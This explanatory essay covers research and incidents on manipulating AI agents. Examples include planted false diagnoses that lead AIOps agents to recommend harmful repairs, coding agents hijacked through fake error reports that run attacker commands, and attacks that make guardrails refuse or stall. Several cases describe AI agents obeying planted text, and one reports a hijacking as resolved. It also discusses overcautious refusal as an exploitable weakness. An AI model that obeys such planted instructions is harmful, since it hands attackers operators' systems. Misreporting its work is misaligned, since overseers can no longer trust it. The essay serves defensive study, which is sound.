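Companies now use language-model agents for part of the on-call engineer's job. The agents work out why a website is failing, then fix it or tell a person how to. Vendors call the field *AIOps*, for "AI for IT operations". An outsider gets little feedback from such an agent but may not need it, because the agent's response to errors is easy to guess.

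### From alert to repair

A repair agent judges the state of a system from its *telemetry*, which comes in three kinds. Logs are records of single events, such as a failed login. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. Traces follow one request through the many small programs that make up a modern website.

*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, describes a cycle that such agents share. An alert usually starts the agent, for example when failed requests pass a threshold. Some agents start when a user files a ticket, and others inspect the system on a schedule. The agent then reads telemetry and runs commands over several rounds until it decides on a cause. Finally, it submits a diagnosis and a remedy, which an engineer or another agent carries out.

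In a longer 2025 version of the paper, Pasquini and colleagues describe an agent that received an alert about "page not found" errors. The agent listed the running programs, read logs and traces, and checked the firewall. It concluded that a configuration mistake had cut off the site's recommendation service, and it proposed corrected settings. The fault was real, because somebody had misconfigured the system for the test.

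A member of the public can influence most of this cycle:

| Stage | What the agent relies on | What an outsider with public access can do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | A count of failed requests, or a ticket | Cause real failures, or file a ticket where the public may |
| Telemetry | Records of what went wrong | Add records, including some of their wording |
| Diagnosis | An explanation that fits the records | Suggest one |
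| Repair | The permissions the operator gave it | Nothing directly |

The outsider can influence the wording because software that logs an error often also logs what the user typed or requested, to help engineers find the cause. A visitor whose request fails can therefore leave their own words in a company's records. The visitor can't edit or delete older entries but doesn't need to, so protections against tampering with logs are little help.

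The outsider depends entirely on the agent at the repair stage. If an engineer has to approve the change, the harmful remedy must also look ordinary.

### 180 trials on healthy systems

Pasquini's team attacked three demonstration applications from AIOpsLab, a test bed for repair agents: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site. None of them had a fault. The attacking program caused more than 100 failed requests in a minute, which was enough to trigger an alert from the monitoring system. It also left text in the telemetry that gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair. The right conclusion would have been that the site was healthy and somebody was sending it bad requests.

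Each recommended repair would have helped an attacker. One would have installed software from a source the attacker controlled, another would have rolled a program back to an old version with known security holes, and the third would have weakened a security setting. The attacking program had only a visitor's access and had no information about the agent or the model behind it.

The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash. Flash adds supervision of the agent's workflow and lets the agent draw on past failures. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). The researchers ran every combination of application, design, model and repair five times, for a total of 180 trials. On average, the agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of trials.

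| What varied | Setting | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Harmful repair | Install from the attacker's source | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |
| | Return to a vulnerable version | 93% |

These figures count harmful recommendations, whether or not an engineer would have approved them. Another model, o4-mini, judged whether each recommendation matched the attacker's aim. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, though with a sample that small the error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The comparison was simple, so the true error rate is probably much lower.

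The applications differed mainly in what they recorded. The hotel site let outsiders put text only into traces, and only as part of a web address, which garbled it. The shop kept a lot of telemetry that visitors can't affect, so an agent could easily finish its work without seeing the planted text. For every 100 requests, the attacking program planted about 75 records in the social network's telemetry, 22 in the hotel site's and five or six in the shop's. The attack still worked more often on the shop than on the hotel site, so a few readable records seem to have been more effective than many garbled ones.

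Attacks on GPT-4.1 failed in about 14 of 90 trials, compared with 4 for GPT-4o, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1, the better model, noticed more often that the planted text didn't belong in a log. They also suggest that returning to an older version worked best because it most resembles a normal repair, but it led the other two by about three trials in 60, which could easily be luck.

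Even the combination of Flash and GPT-4.1 recommended the harmful repair in 82.2% of trials. When the same combination ran without an alert and the agent inspected the system on its own schedule, the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs. So an operator can't solve the problem just by making the alert harder to set off.

Few of the failed attacks failed because an agent saw through them. The paper's breakdown covers 20 failures. In about nine, the planted text never reached the agent, and in about seven the agent ignored it or gave it little weight. The agents recognised an attack in only about four. (The paper's figures don't quite agree here, since the hotel site's 82% implies 11 failures and the breakdown lists 13.)

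### An explanation works where an order fails

Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attack with ten generic prompt injections from public sources, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions. They attached a harmful repair to each one and left the rest of the attack unchanged. They tested the combination that had been easiest to attack, ReAct with GPT-4o on the social network, with the model's external safety filters switched off. They ran each injection three times, and none worked. The agent identified the text as malicious and proposed suitable countermeasures in 53.6% of runs, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of rounds in 3.6%. These percentages fit 28 runs, though the design implies 30.

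The comparison is a little unfair to prompt injection, because the ten orders were stock phrases of a kind that developers train models to refuse, whereas the false diagnoses were tailored to each site. The result shows that fitting explanations worked better than crude orders, but well-disguised orders might have worked much better than these did.

The runs in which the agent ignored the order come closest to showing the effect of a faked cue alone. The paper counts them as failed attacks because the attacker didn't get the repair it wanted. But the agent still diagnosed a problem and proposed a remedy, typically for the burst of failed requests, on a site where nothing was broken. The planted words played no part in this, so the errors alone would have been enough for an outsider who only wanted to waste the operator's time or provoke a needless change.

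Prompt-injection detectors gave little protection against the false diagnoses. The team ran three of them on the agents' input, line by line. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2 flagged none of the planted text, and a research system called DataSentinel flagged 15% of it. None flagged a clean line. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in refund disputes, where a detector caught most planted instructions but missed most false statements of fact.

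### True details in a false diagnosis

The paper follows one attack on the social network from start to finish. The agent looked at several metrics, then read the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It also looked at traces before submitting its report. The report repeated the false cause and added the exact name and version of the server software, which the planted text had not mentioned and the agent had found itself.

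Pasquini and colleagues report that agents often added correct details from the system to a false diagnosis, and they consider this a particular danger. A reviewer who checks the version number, for example, will find it correct and may assume that the agent investigated the rest as carefully. The details also come from inside the system, so they don't look like anything an outsider could have supplied. The researchers expect these details to help a false diagnosis get past both human reviewers and reviewing models, but they didn't test this on either.

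An engineer who thought about the stated cause would have had reason to doubt it. The report attributed "page not found" errors to an encryption mismatch, but when a browser and a server can't agree on encryption, the browser never requests a page, so the server can't reply that the page is missing. Repair advice is also unusual in an error log. A tired engineer might miss both points, especially if the report gives the correct version number.

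### Is this reward hacking?

Pasquini and colleagues call their technique *adversarial reward-hacking*. They reason that an agent tends to favor easy solutions to its task, so an outsider can plant one and expect the agent to take it. The longer version of the paper defines the term more loosely, as input that leads an agent to plausible but wrong conclusions about its task without changing its overall goal.

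The looser definition fits the experiments well, but it describes deception rather than reward hacking in the usual sense. The agents in these trials were not learning from a score, and none of them found a flaw in how anyone judged their work. The term does capture one similarity, which is that an agent can deliver a convincing report instead of a working repair.

Eagerness may still explain why the agents accepted the false diagnosis, but they may also have believed the log because logs are usually accurate, or had no better idea of what was wrong. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

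Some evidence supports the last of these. While testing a defence called AIOpsShield, the team ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 ordinary tasks with real faults and no attacker. Without the defence, the agent detected a fault in 8 of the 9 runs that asked it to, but it failed all 9 runs that asked it to analyse the cause, so it would have little basis for rejecting a ready-made answer.

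The agents' behaviour doesn't look especially hasty, either. In the attack on the social network, the agent kept reading telemetry after it had seen the planted text, and it looked up facts its report didn't need. In the runs without an alert, agents averaged 12 to 21 of the 35 rounds allowed. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many rounds a careful agent would have needed.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could give the agent full credit for reporting that nothing is wrong, which should help if it is biased toward producing a repair. They could move the same text from the log to a source the agent has less reason to trust, which should help if it accepts whatever the log contains. Or they could give it the true explanation for the apparent fault alongside the false one and see whether it can choose between them.

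Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the 90% success rate is a poor estimate of how often the attack would work on a repair agent built today. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 suggests that newer models resist better, but two models from one company are too few to establish a trend. Later demonstrations on coding agents give some idea of how newer systems behave, though they use a different kind of deception.

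### A command inside a fake error report

On 9 June 2026, Tenet Security, a start-up that sells security for AI agents, published *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, which describes an attack Tenet named "Agentjacking". The target was Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Many errors happen in a visitor's browser, so a website has to give every browser a key for sending reports. The key is public by design and can't be used to read anything.

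Tenet used such keys to submit fake reports containing a command disguised as Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with outstanding errors, the agent fetched the report and ran the command with the developer's permissions. An attacker could use that access to steal passwords, cloud credentials and private code.

The Hacker News reported that Tenet tested the attack on more than 100 organisations and had an 85% success rate. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. It isn't clear from the reports whether the 85% is a share of fake errors, agents or organisations, so it isn't directly comparable with the success rate in Pasquini's trials.

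Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that would accept a fake report from an attacker. But some of them may have no coding agent connected to Sentry, and others may have agents that ask before running a command.

The tests covered Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three of the most popular coding agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* adds that agents ran the command even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. But in the refund disputes, a written reminder about sources cut successful attacks roughly in half. The wording may explain the difference, because that reminder named the records the agent should trust, while an agent told to ignore "untrusted data" still has to decide whether a Sentry report counts as untrusted.

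Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific string, but an attack worded differently might get past it. Sentry's position is partly reasonable, because a service that takes crash reports from any browser can't distinguish invented crashes from real ones. But Sentry could mark the text that came from outside before an agent reads it. CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

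Tenet's attack is closer to a planted instruction than to a faked fault. The invented error gives the agent a reason to open the report, but the harm comes from a command the attacker wrote, and almost any error could have carried it. Under the authority-based definition, this is clearly prompt injection, because visitors to a website have no right to decide what runs on a developer's computer. The cue the attacker fakes is the source of the advice, which appears to be Sentry. The false diagnoses in Pasquini's trials fall between Tenet's attack and a bare burst of errors, because they described a fault and also recommended a response.

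SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes further attacks that Tenet demonstrated at the DEF CON security conference in 2026. In one, a Cloudflare firewall blocked a malicious request and copied it word for word into a log. When an analyst asked Claude Code to review the event, the agent followed the instructions in the blocked request and pointed the web domain of the analyst's company at the attacker. It then reported the issue as resolved. Tenet says the attack worked 9 times out of 10.

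Another attack went through Seer, Sentry's own AI agent. Seer read a crafted error report, adopted the fake fix as its own conclusion and passed it to a coding agent, which trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. Seer's endorsement made the outsider's claim look better supported than it was, as the correct version number did in the false diagnosis. If the coding agent had checked where the advice came from, it would have found Seer, which it had good reason to trust. It would also have had to check where Seer got the fix.

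These demonstrations suggest that newer agents remain vulnerable to text planted in error records. They are less useful for estimating how often such attacks succeed, because Tenet chose which to present and benefits commercially from alarming results. They also don't show how newer agents respond to a false diagnosis that contains no command.

### Network defenders misled by ordinary activity

Some agents that defend computer networks read only counts of events, such as logins and failed requests, so an outsider can't give them a written instruction or a false explanation. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can still mislead such an agent just by behaving like a normal user.

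The defender learned by reinforcement learning on a simulated network of ten computers, where an intruder was trying to steal a valuable file. At each step, the defender could cut off a computer or move it to a decoy network that held a fake file. It received the most reward for trapping the intruder in the decoy and lost reward for disturbing uncompromised computers. With the best of three learning methods, its average reward came close to the maximum of 1 because it learned to let the intruder steal the fake file.

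The researchers then trained the same kind of defender, with the same settings, against an intruder who also did things ordinary users do, such as copying files between computers. The defender never learned a suitable strategy, and the intruder stole the real file most of the time. Ordinary-looking activity had made the event counts a much poorer guide to which machines were under attack.

Molina-Markham's team chose this kind of deception because it seemed more realistic than the alternatives. Earlier studies had let attackers alter a defender's observations or rewards directly, but encryption and similar measures can protect logs from such tampering. Those measures can't stop an attacker from taking ordinary actions on a network that the logs then record correctly.

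*Network Defense is Not a Game*, a short companion paper by Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021), concludes that defenders trained this way are "vulnerable to simple deception". The experiment supports a narrower claim, because the intruder already controlled computers inside the network, which most outsiders do not. The deception also took place while the defender was learning, so it kept good habits from forming rather than exploiting existing ones. Pasquini and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas in which attackers influenced a defender's actions by manipulating its signals, but those attackers had also already broken into part of the system.

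In a simulation from *The MAL Simulator* (September 2026), a false-alert rate of 1% wiped out roughly three quarters of the benefit of defending a network. The defender, which followed fixed rules, scored about −6,100 on average when every alert was genuine and about −61,700 with the false alerts, compared with −81,000 for a defender that did nothing. The false alerts were random, and the defender had learned nothing that an outsider could exploit. The drop is consistent with the earlier arithmetic for the maintenance agent's alarms. An outsider who could choose when and where the false alerts appeared might need even fewer.

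## Can outsiders stall an agent by triggering its caution or its sense of progress?

Outsiders can exploit an agent's readiness to repair things by faking faults. They can also gain when an agent does nothing useful, whether it stops, refuses, or stays busy with pointless work.

### When a needless stop is the right choice

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to stop for a possible hazard, and p is the probability that the hazard is real given everything the agent observes. Stopping for nothing costs the operator S, and carrying on into a real hazard costs H. On average, stopping costs (1 − p) × S and carrying on costs p × H, so stopping is better when

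p × H > (1 − p) × S, which is the same as p > S ÷ (S + H)

If a needless stop costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 99, the threshold is 1 ÷ 100, or 1%.

Suppose an agent's alarm normally sounds five times a month, three times for a real hazard and twice for nothing. An outsider then adds 95 fake alarms a month, which cuts the share of alarms that are real from 60% to 3% and raises the number of needless stops from 2 to 97. If missing a real hazard does as much harm as 99 needless stops, ignoring the alarm would do as much harm as 297 needless stops, so the agent should still stop every time.

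For the maintenance agent in the first section, the two kinds of error were equally bad, so its threshold was one half, and it should have stopped acting on its alarm once fakes cut the share of real faults to 5%. It could have avoided being exploited by tracking how often its alarms were right. But when missing a real problem is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, an agent can know that 97 alarms in 100 are fake and still be right to stop for all of them, because the outsider is exploiting the operator's own view of which error is worse.

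At 297 false alarms a month, stopping for an alarm does as much expected harm as ignoring it, and beyond that the agent should ignore it. By then the outsider has made the alarm useless. The more harmful a missed hazard is compared with a needless stop, the more false alarms it takes to reach that point. This assumes the agent has no easy way to check whether an alarm is real.

### Traffic cones on driverless taxis

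In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. Each car flashed its lights and stayed still until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times over a few months, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group also demonstrated the method on TikTok. State regulators were about to vote on letting the taxis' operators, Waymo and Cruise, carry passengers at all hours, and later approved the change.

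The cars were on public streets and reacted predictably to a cheap traffic cone. The group gained attention. One organiser told reporters that it was funny to see a car backed by billions of dollars disabled by a common traffic cone.

Neither company explained why the cars stopped, so it's unclear whether they had learned to stop or been programmed to. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student who studied open-source driving software, told reporters that such software can be as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be very serious. Wan said the software may then fail to drive normally when the road is safe. These findings didn't come from Waymo's or Cruise's cars.

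The cue was also partly accurate, since there was a cone on the bonnet. A human driver would have stopped too, then got out and removed it. The cars couldn't do that, so a stop that might take a driver half a minute lasted until somebody came. Some of the harm from a long stop falls on people who don't own the car. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work, for example by blocking firehouse driveways. KQED does not link these incidents to the cones, but they show how serious that harm can be. A company that counts only its own losses will set S too low, and its cars will stop too readily.

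### Pedestrians who know the car will brake

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that people would take advantage of cautious cars. It compares a street crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians nearly always yield, even when they have the right of way, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

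The pedestrian's decision has the same form as the stopping rule. If the benefit of crossing now is b and the harm of being hit is D, stepping out is worthwhile when the chance that the car fails to stop is below b ÷ (b + D). Someone who thinks being hit is a million times worse than waiting will step out only if that chance is under about one in a million. Human drivers aren't that reliable, but a car that always brakes when it has the distance to do so might be, and then saving a few seconds is reason enough to walk into the road.

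This pedestrian really is in the road, so p is 1 and the car should stop whatever its threshold. Better sensors would not help, and neither would knowing who caused the hazard. Exploiting a proxy normally requires a fake that is easier to produce than the real thing, but this car stops so reliably that the pedestrian can create a real hazard at little risk.

Millard-Ball expected driverless cars to be slow in dense city centres as a result, and thought planners might fence pedestrians off or give them more of the street. The cars might also cut in front of one another, since each could count on the other to brake. According to a summary from UC Santa Cruz, this strategic disadvantage could hold back the adoption of driverless cars.

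The evidence since then is thin. According to The Drive, Millard-Ball notes in the paper that the argument assumes people can tell which cars are driverless. The San Francisco protesters could tell well enough to pick out their targets. Their protests also confirm that some people will exploit a car's caution when they have a reason to, though activists are a poor guide to what commuters will do.

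Pedestrians can't be sure of crossing "with impunity", as Millard-Ball put it. A self-driving Uber with a safety driver aboard killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In San Francisco, a Waymo ran over a dog and a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. Waymo and Cruise said their cars had driven millions of miles without a driver and without killing or critically injuring anyone, but a pedestrian who has read about these incidents might still wait. A direct test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and ordinary cars on the same streets.

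### Making a safeguard refuse

Developers make language models cautious by training them to decline harmful requests, and often add a separate model, a *guardrail*, that screens inputs and outputs. Attackers usually try to get harmful requests past these safeguards. In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) instead made safeguards block harmless requests, such as general questions, maths problems and programming tasks. They used a program to search for short strings that would make a safeguard classify almost any request as unsafe. The strings averaged about 11 to 77 characters, depending on the safeguard and the set-up, and many looked meaningless.

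| Safeguard | What the attacker can see | Blocked, string at the end | Blocked, string at a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | The model's weights | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Its replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Its replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Its replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, were easier to trigger. When the attacker had the model's weights and placed the string at a random position, the attack caused the first version to block 53.5% of requests and the second to block 79.6%. Strings that worked on Llama Guard 3 caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. Two defences made the attack less successful but left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of truly unsafe requests.

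The study's weak point is how the string gets into somebody else's request. The attacker must change a template on the user's computer, either by exploiting a software flaw or by tricking the user into installing a malicious template. Anyone who can do that has more access than an ordinary outsider and could probably cause trouble more simply, though a user might take longer to notice a run of refusals than a crash.

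Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, needed less access. They attacked systems that look up documents relevant to a question and have a language model answer from them. A business with bad reviews might want such a system to say nothing about it. The researchers only added one document to the collection. Across six fairly small open models, the system then refused to answer between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before. The stated reason was either a lack of information or a risk that the answer would be harmful or misleading. Unlike a wrong answer, a reply such as "I don't know" gives users little to fact-check.

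A planted document took about 160 rounds of trial and error on average, and the attacker had to know the exact wording of the question. A document built for one model rarely worked on another. In a small test directly against GPT-4o, the attack blocked one question in ten. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a standard safety benchmark were more vulnerable, which makes sense if readiness to refuse raises a model's score.

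### Malware that a scanner declines to read

By June 2026, criminals were also exploiting models' refusals. Many software teams use a language model to check whether unfamiliar code packages are dangerous. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that began with text on a subject models are trained to avoid. The text was meant to make the model refuse before it reported the malicious code underneath, and did not claim that the file was safe.

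Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude refused regardless of how it received the file. Gemini refused when called from a program, but its chatbot version caught the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the trick and the malware. When a model refused, it had often started to describe the danger before the guardrail cut it off and replaced its analysis with a refusal.

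ESET, another security company, found the same trick in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. Neither case shows that a scanner in use let the malware through. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), conventional detection still works on such files, and the trick threatens only systems that rely on a language model first.

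The stopping rule explains why a refusal that is sensible in a chat window becomes a weakness in a scanner. A needless refusal annoys a chat user, but it can let malware through a scanner if the surrounding software treats "no answer" as "nothing found". Because a needless refusal does more harm in a scanner, the threshold for refusing should be higher, but the guardrail still uses the one that suited chat. Cohen advises treating a refusal as a failed test and sending the file to a person or another tool, which reduces that harm without changing the model.

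### Slowing down the checker

Some agents submit every proposed action to a guardrail and wait while it reasons about whether the action is safe. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that resembled the guardrail's own list of risks to assess. The guardrail worked through the extra items as if they were part of its job. Six earlier methods, including some that planted hard puzzles, had lengthened a guardrail's reasoning by at most 20%, because the guardrail treated the puzzles as material to inspect. The new text made the reasoning 13 to 63 times as long across eight models.

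On a mock shopping site, the average time per check rose from 1.28 to 35.28 seconds. A time limit is the obvious remedy, but the operator then has to decide what happens when it runs out.

| Condition | Shopping tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 5 |
| Attack, 30-second limit, then allow | 6 of 10 | 17 |
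| Attack, 30-second limit, then block | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few for the difference between five and six to mean much. The unreviewed actions are more worrying. Under the "allow" rule, the agent filled in payment details and placed an order while ten of its checks timed out. Under the "block" rule, 34 of its 55 actions failed. An operator who thinks a missed hazard is much worse than a needless stop will choose to block, which lets the attacker stall the agent as intended.

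Text planted in a project's files led a coding agent to rate harmless actions as high-risk, which it never did without the text. The text stays in the project, so it can slow down every later session that reads it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guardrails do worse because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. The same web page increased delays 27.6 times on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 6.9 times on DeepSeek-R1, which is built to reason at length. The closed models in the main test were all small or fast versions. In one of the four applied tests, on a desktop agent, the researchers forced the guardrail to keep writing past its normal end, which an outsider can't do by planting text.

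A related attack, *OTora* (2026), makes the agent itself reason too much while all its actions stay correct. Safeguards that look for wrong actions therefore don't detect the attack, and the operator may notice only a higher bill.

### Decoys for hostile agents

Defenders can waste an agent's effort too. Hostile *penetration agents* break into websites by trying something, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Such an agent treats a password file or a new server address as a sign of progress, and a defender can plant as many fake ones as it likes.

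In an early example, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, Heckel (2024) set up *honeypots*, machines whose only purpose is to attract intruders. The honeypots' responses contained planted instructions that could turn an intruding agent against the attacker using it, and even cause code to run on the attacker's computer. Heckel found the method effective against the models of the time.

Planted text of that kind works less well than it used to. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 fixed decoys, including misleading files and planted instructions, and none of them stopped the agents. The agents ignored six decoys because these were irrelevant to what they were trying at the time. They dropped five after one or two checks, and passed over the other two because they already had better evidence about the real target.

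AgentSnare instead builds its decoy as the intruder explores. It advertises a fake maintenance login in places where attackers usually look. Once an agent is inside, a small language model invents each file or database record the agent requests. A second component tracks everything the model has invented, so a password found in one file still works ten commands later. The researchers trained the model on simulated break-ins, keeping at each step the version of the decoy most likely to hold the attacker's interest.

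They tested it on 15 web applications with known security holes, against agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3, which made 60 pairs of attacker and application. Each agent had three attempts of up to 200 actions.

| Defence | Actions spent in the decoy | Success reports based on decoy evidence | Pairs with a real break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed decoys | – | – | 29 of 60 |
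| Cowrie (scripted honeypot) | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd (adaptive honeypot) | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

The third column is the best evidence that the agents mistook the decoy for progress. They submitted 724 reports claiming to have finished the job, and 648 of those were based on things they had found in the decoy.

Keeping the invented replies consistent mattered more than using a more capable model to write them. In a separate test with one attacker, a larger general-purpose model that invented replies one at a time left 4 of 15 applications open to a break-in. Adding the record-keeping component reduced that to 1, and AgentSnare's small trained model with the same component left none open.

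Although the agents broke into nothing, an attacker with a budget of 2,000 actions might get through, because about half of the agents' actions still went somewhere other than the decoy. Rouxii, an agent that looks for signs of a trap, also broke into nothing. But it ran on GPT-5.4 and managed only three break-ins without any defence, so AgentSnare had little to prevent. Claude Opus 4.6 broke into 13 of the 15 undefended applications and would have been a harder test, but nobody had warned it about decoys.

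### When is it fair to exploit an agent?

AgentSnare and Shai-Hulud both make an agent fail at its job by arranging what it reads, so the technique alone doesn't determine which use is justified. AgentSnare is easier to justify because the defender owns the website, the intruder has no permission to be there, and the site's ordinary users lose nothing. A business that jams a search system to hide its bad reviews doesn't meet the last condition, because its customers go without an answer.

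A defensive decoy can catch the wrong agent. AgentSnare advertises its fake login partly in files that search engines read for legitimate reasons, and a security tester hired by the owner could waste a day inside it. Heckel's honeypots raise a harder problem. Intruders often work through hijacked computers, so code meant for the attacker may run on a bystander's machine.

The cone protests are more open to dispute. The cars had permission to be on the road, and KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* quotes Waymo calling the protest "vandalism". The activists replied that regulators should listen to the people who have to live with the cars. They worked in public, as the Norwegian traders had, but stayed anonymous because they weren't sure the protest was legal.

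Defenders who rely on this weakness also benefit if it lasts. Training that teaches maintenance agents to doubt planted evidence would probably work on penetration agents, whose developers can use it too.

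## How much weight should an agent give a cue that others can manipulate?

A maintenance agent can't do its job if it ignores errors, even though outsiders can fake them. Economists and computer scientists have studied how much weight a decision-maker should give such evidence when others know how it will be used. Their models also suggest how often the agent should check that an error is real before acting on it.

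### Unread books

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school chose its pupils by counting books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. The paper models this as a game. A *jury* publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) anyone with features x. A *contestant* who knows the rule then changes x to whatever gives the best result after costs:

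Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is the utility a contestant loses by changing x to y. Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected contestant changes only if c(x, y) is less than 2.

Suppose a school wants to admit families that own at least 100 books, each book costs 0.04, and admission is worth 2 to a family. A family will buy at most 49 books, because 50 would cost as much as admission is worth. If the school requires 100 books, every family that starts with 51 or more gets in. If it requires 149, it admits exactly the families it wants, because a family with 100 books will buy the 49 it needs, while a family with 99 would need 50 and gives up.

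Hardt and colleagues prove that raising the threshold in this way is very close to optimal for a broad class of cost functions. For general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding just a locally optimal rule is hard too.

If the maintenance agent raised its bar as well, say from 100 errors to 500, it would miss the smaller faults, because a faulty server doesn't produce more errors when the bar rises, whereas a family can buy more books. Keeping the bar secret is "not a robust solution" either, as Hardt and colleagues put it, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from past decisions.

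### Why data can deserve less weight than they seem to

The school either accepts a family or rejects it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who can give data more or less weight. One of their examples is a sales platform that judges products by their ratings. A product of true quality η shows a rating of

x = η + mβγ

where γ is the seller's readiness to buy fake reviews, m is how easy ratings are to fake, and β is the weight the platform gives them. The more the platform relies on ratings, the more sellers inflate them. The platform estimates quality as βx plus a constant, and its loss is the average squared error.

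The information is lost because sellers differ in γ. If they all inflated their ratings equally, the platform could subtract the same amount from each. Suppose m is 1, and η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. With the best constant, the platform's loss is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving real differences in quality too little weight, and the second is the error from fake reviews.

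| Weight on ratings (β) | How the platform arrives at it | Loss once sellers adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores ratings | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.32 |
| 0.74 | Re-estimates once, starting from 0.59 | 0.37 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody fakes | 1.00 |

In this example, taking ratings at face value is as bad as ignoring them. The best weight is 0.59, but the platform will be tempted to abandon it. Once sellers have adapted to 0.59, they fake less, and the weight that best fits the resulting ratings is 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26, but sellers would then notice and fake more, raising the loss to 0.37. If the platform keeps re-estimating the weight, it ends up at 0.68. To do better, it has to commit to giving ratings less weight than it would estimate from its latest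 data.

Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 does little harm in itself, because 0.68 is the best weight for the ratings sellers produce at that weight, and small errors around an optimum have little effect. But even a slight reduction leads sellers to fake less, which improves the ratings.

The easier a cue is to fake, the less weight it should get. If m doubles in this example, the best weight falls from 0.59 to 0.42. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should rely relatively more on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current borrowing, if the history is harder to manipulate.

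The result can reverse if the decision-maker values the skill behind the gaming. A college, for instance, may want students who are good at preparing for tests. In one odd case, the worst sellers fake the most. This narrows the gap between good and bad products, so the best weight can be above 1, though still below the weight that re-estimation would produce in the end.

### Is a trained agent committed to its rule?

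An agent whose training has finished resembles a decision-maker who has committed to a rule, because it keeps applying its rule even when the latest data favour a different one. But the platform chose 0.59 with faking in mind, whereas an agent trained on data that nobody had faked learns a weight of about 1 and keeps it after the faking starts. Sellers in the model also know the platform's weight, while outsiders often have to discover an agent's rule by trial and error, and the rule can't deter them until they do.

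Retraining can also undo a commitment. An operator who retrains an agent every month on the latest logs re-estimates the weight each time, which pushes it towards 0.68. An agent that uses its own recent history could drift the same way in one night.

A fixed rule can deter manipulation, but it limits how an operator can respond to a kind of fake that nobody planned for. *Commitment versus Flexibility* analyses the same trade-off for enforcers who cannot commit in advance to a response for every contingency. They have to choose between the deterrent effect of a fixed strategy and the freedom to respond to what an offender has done.

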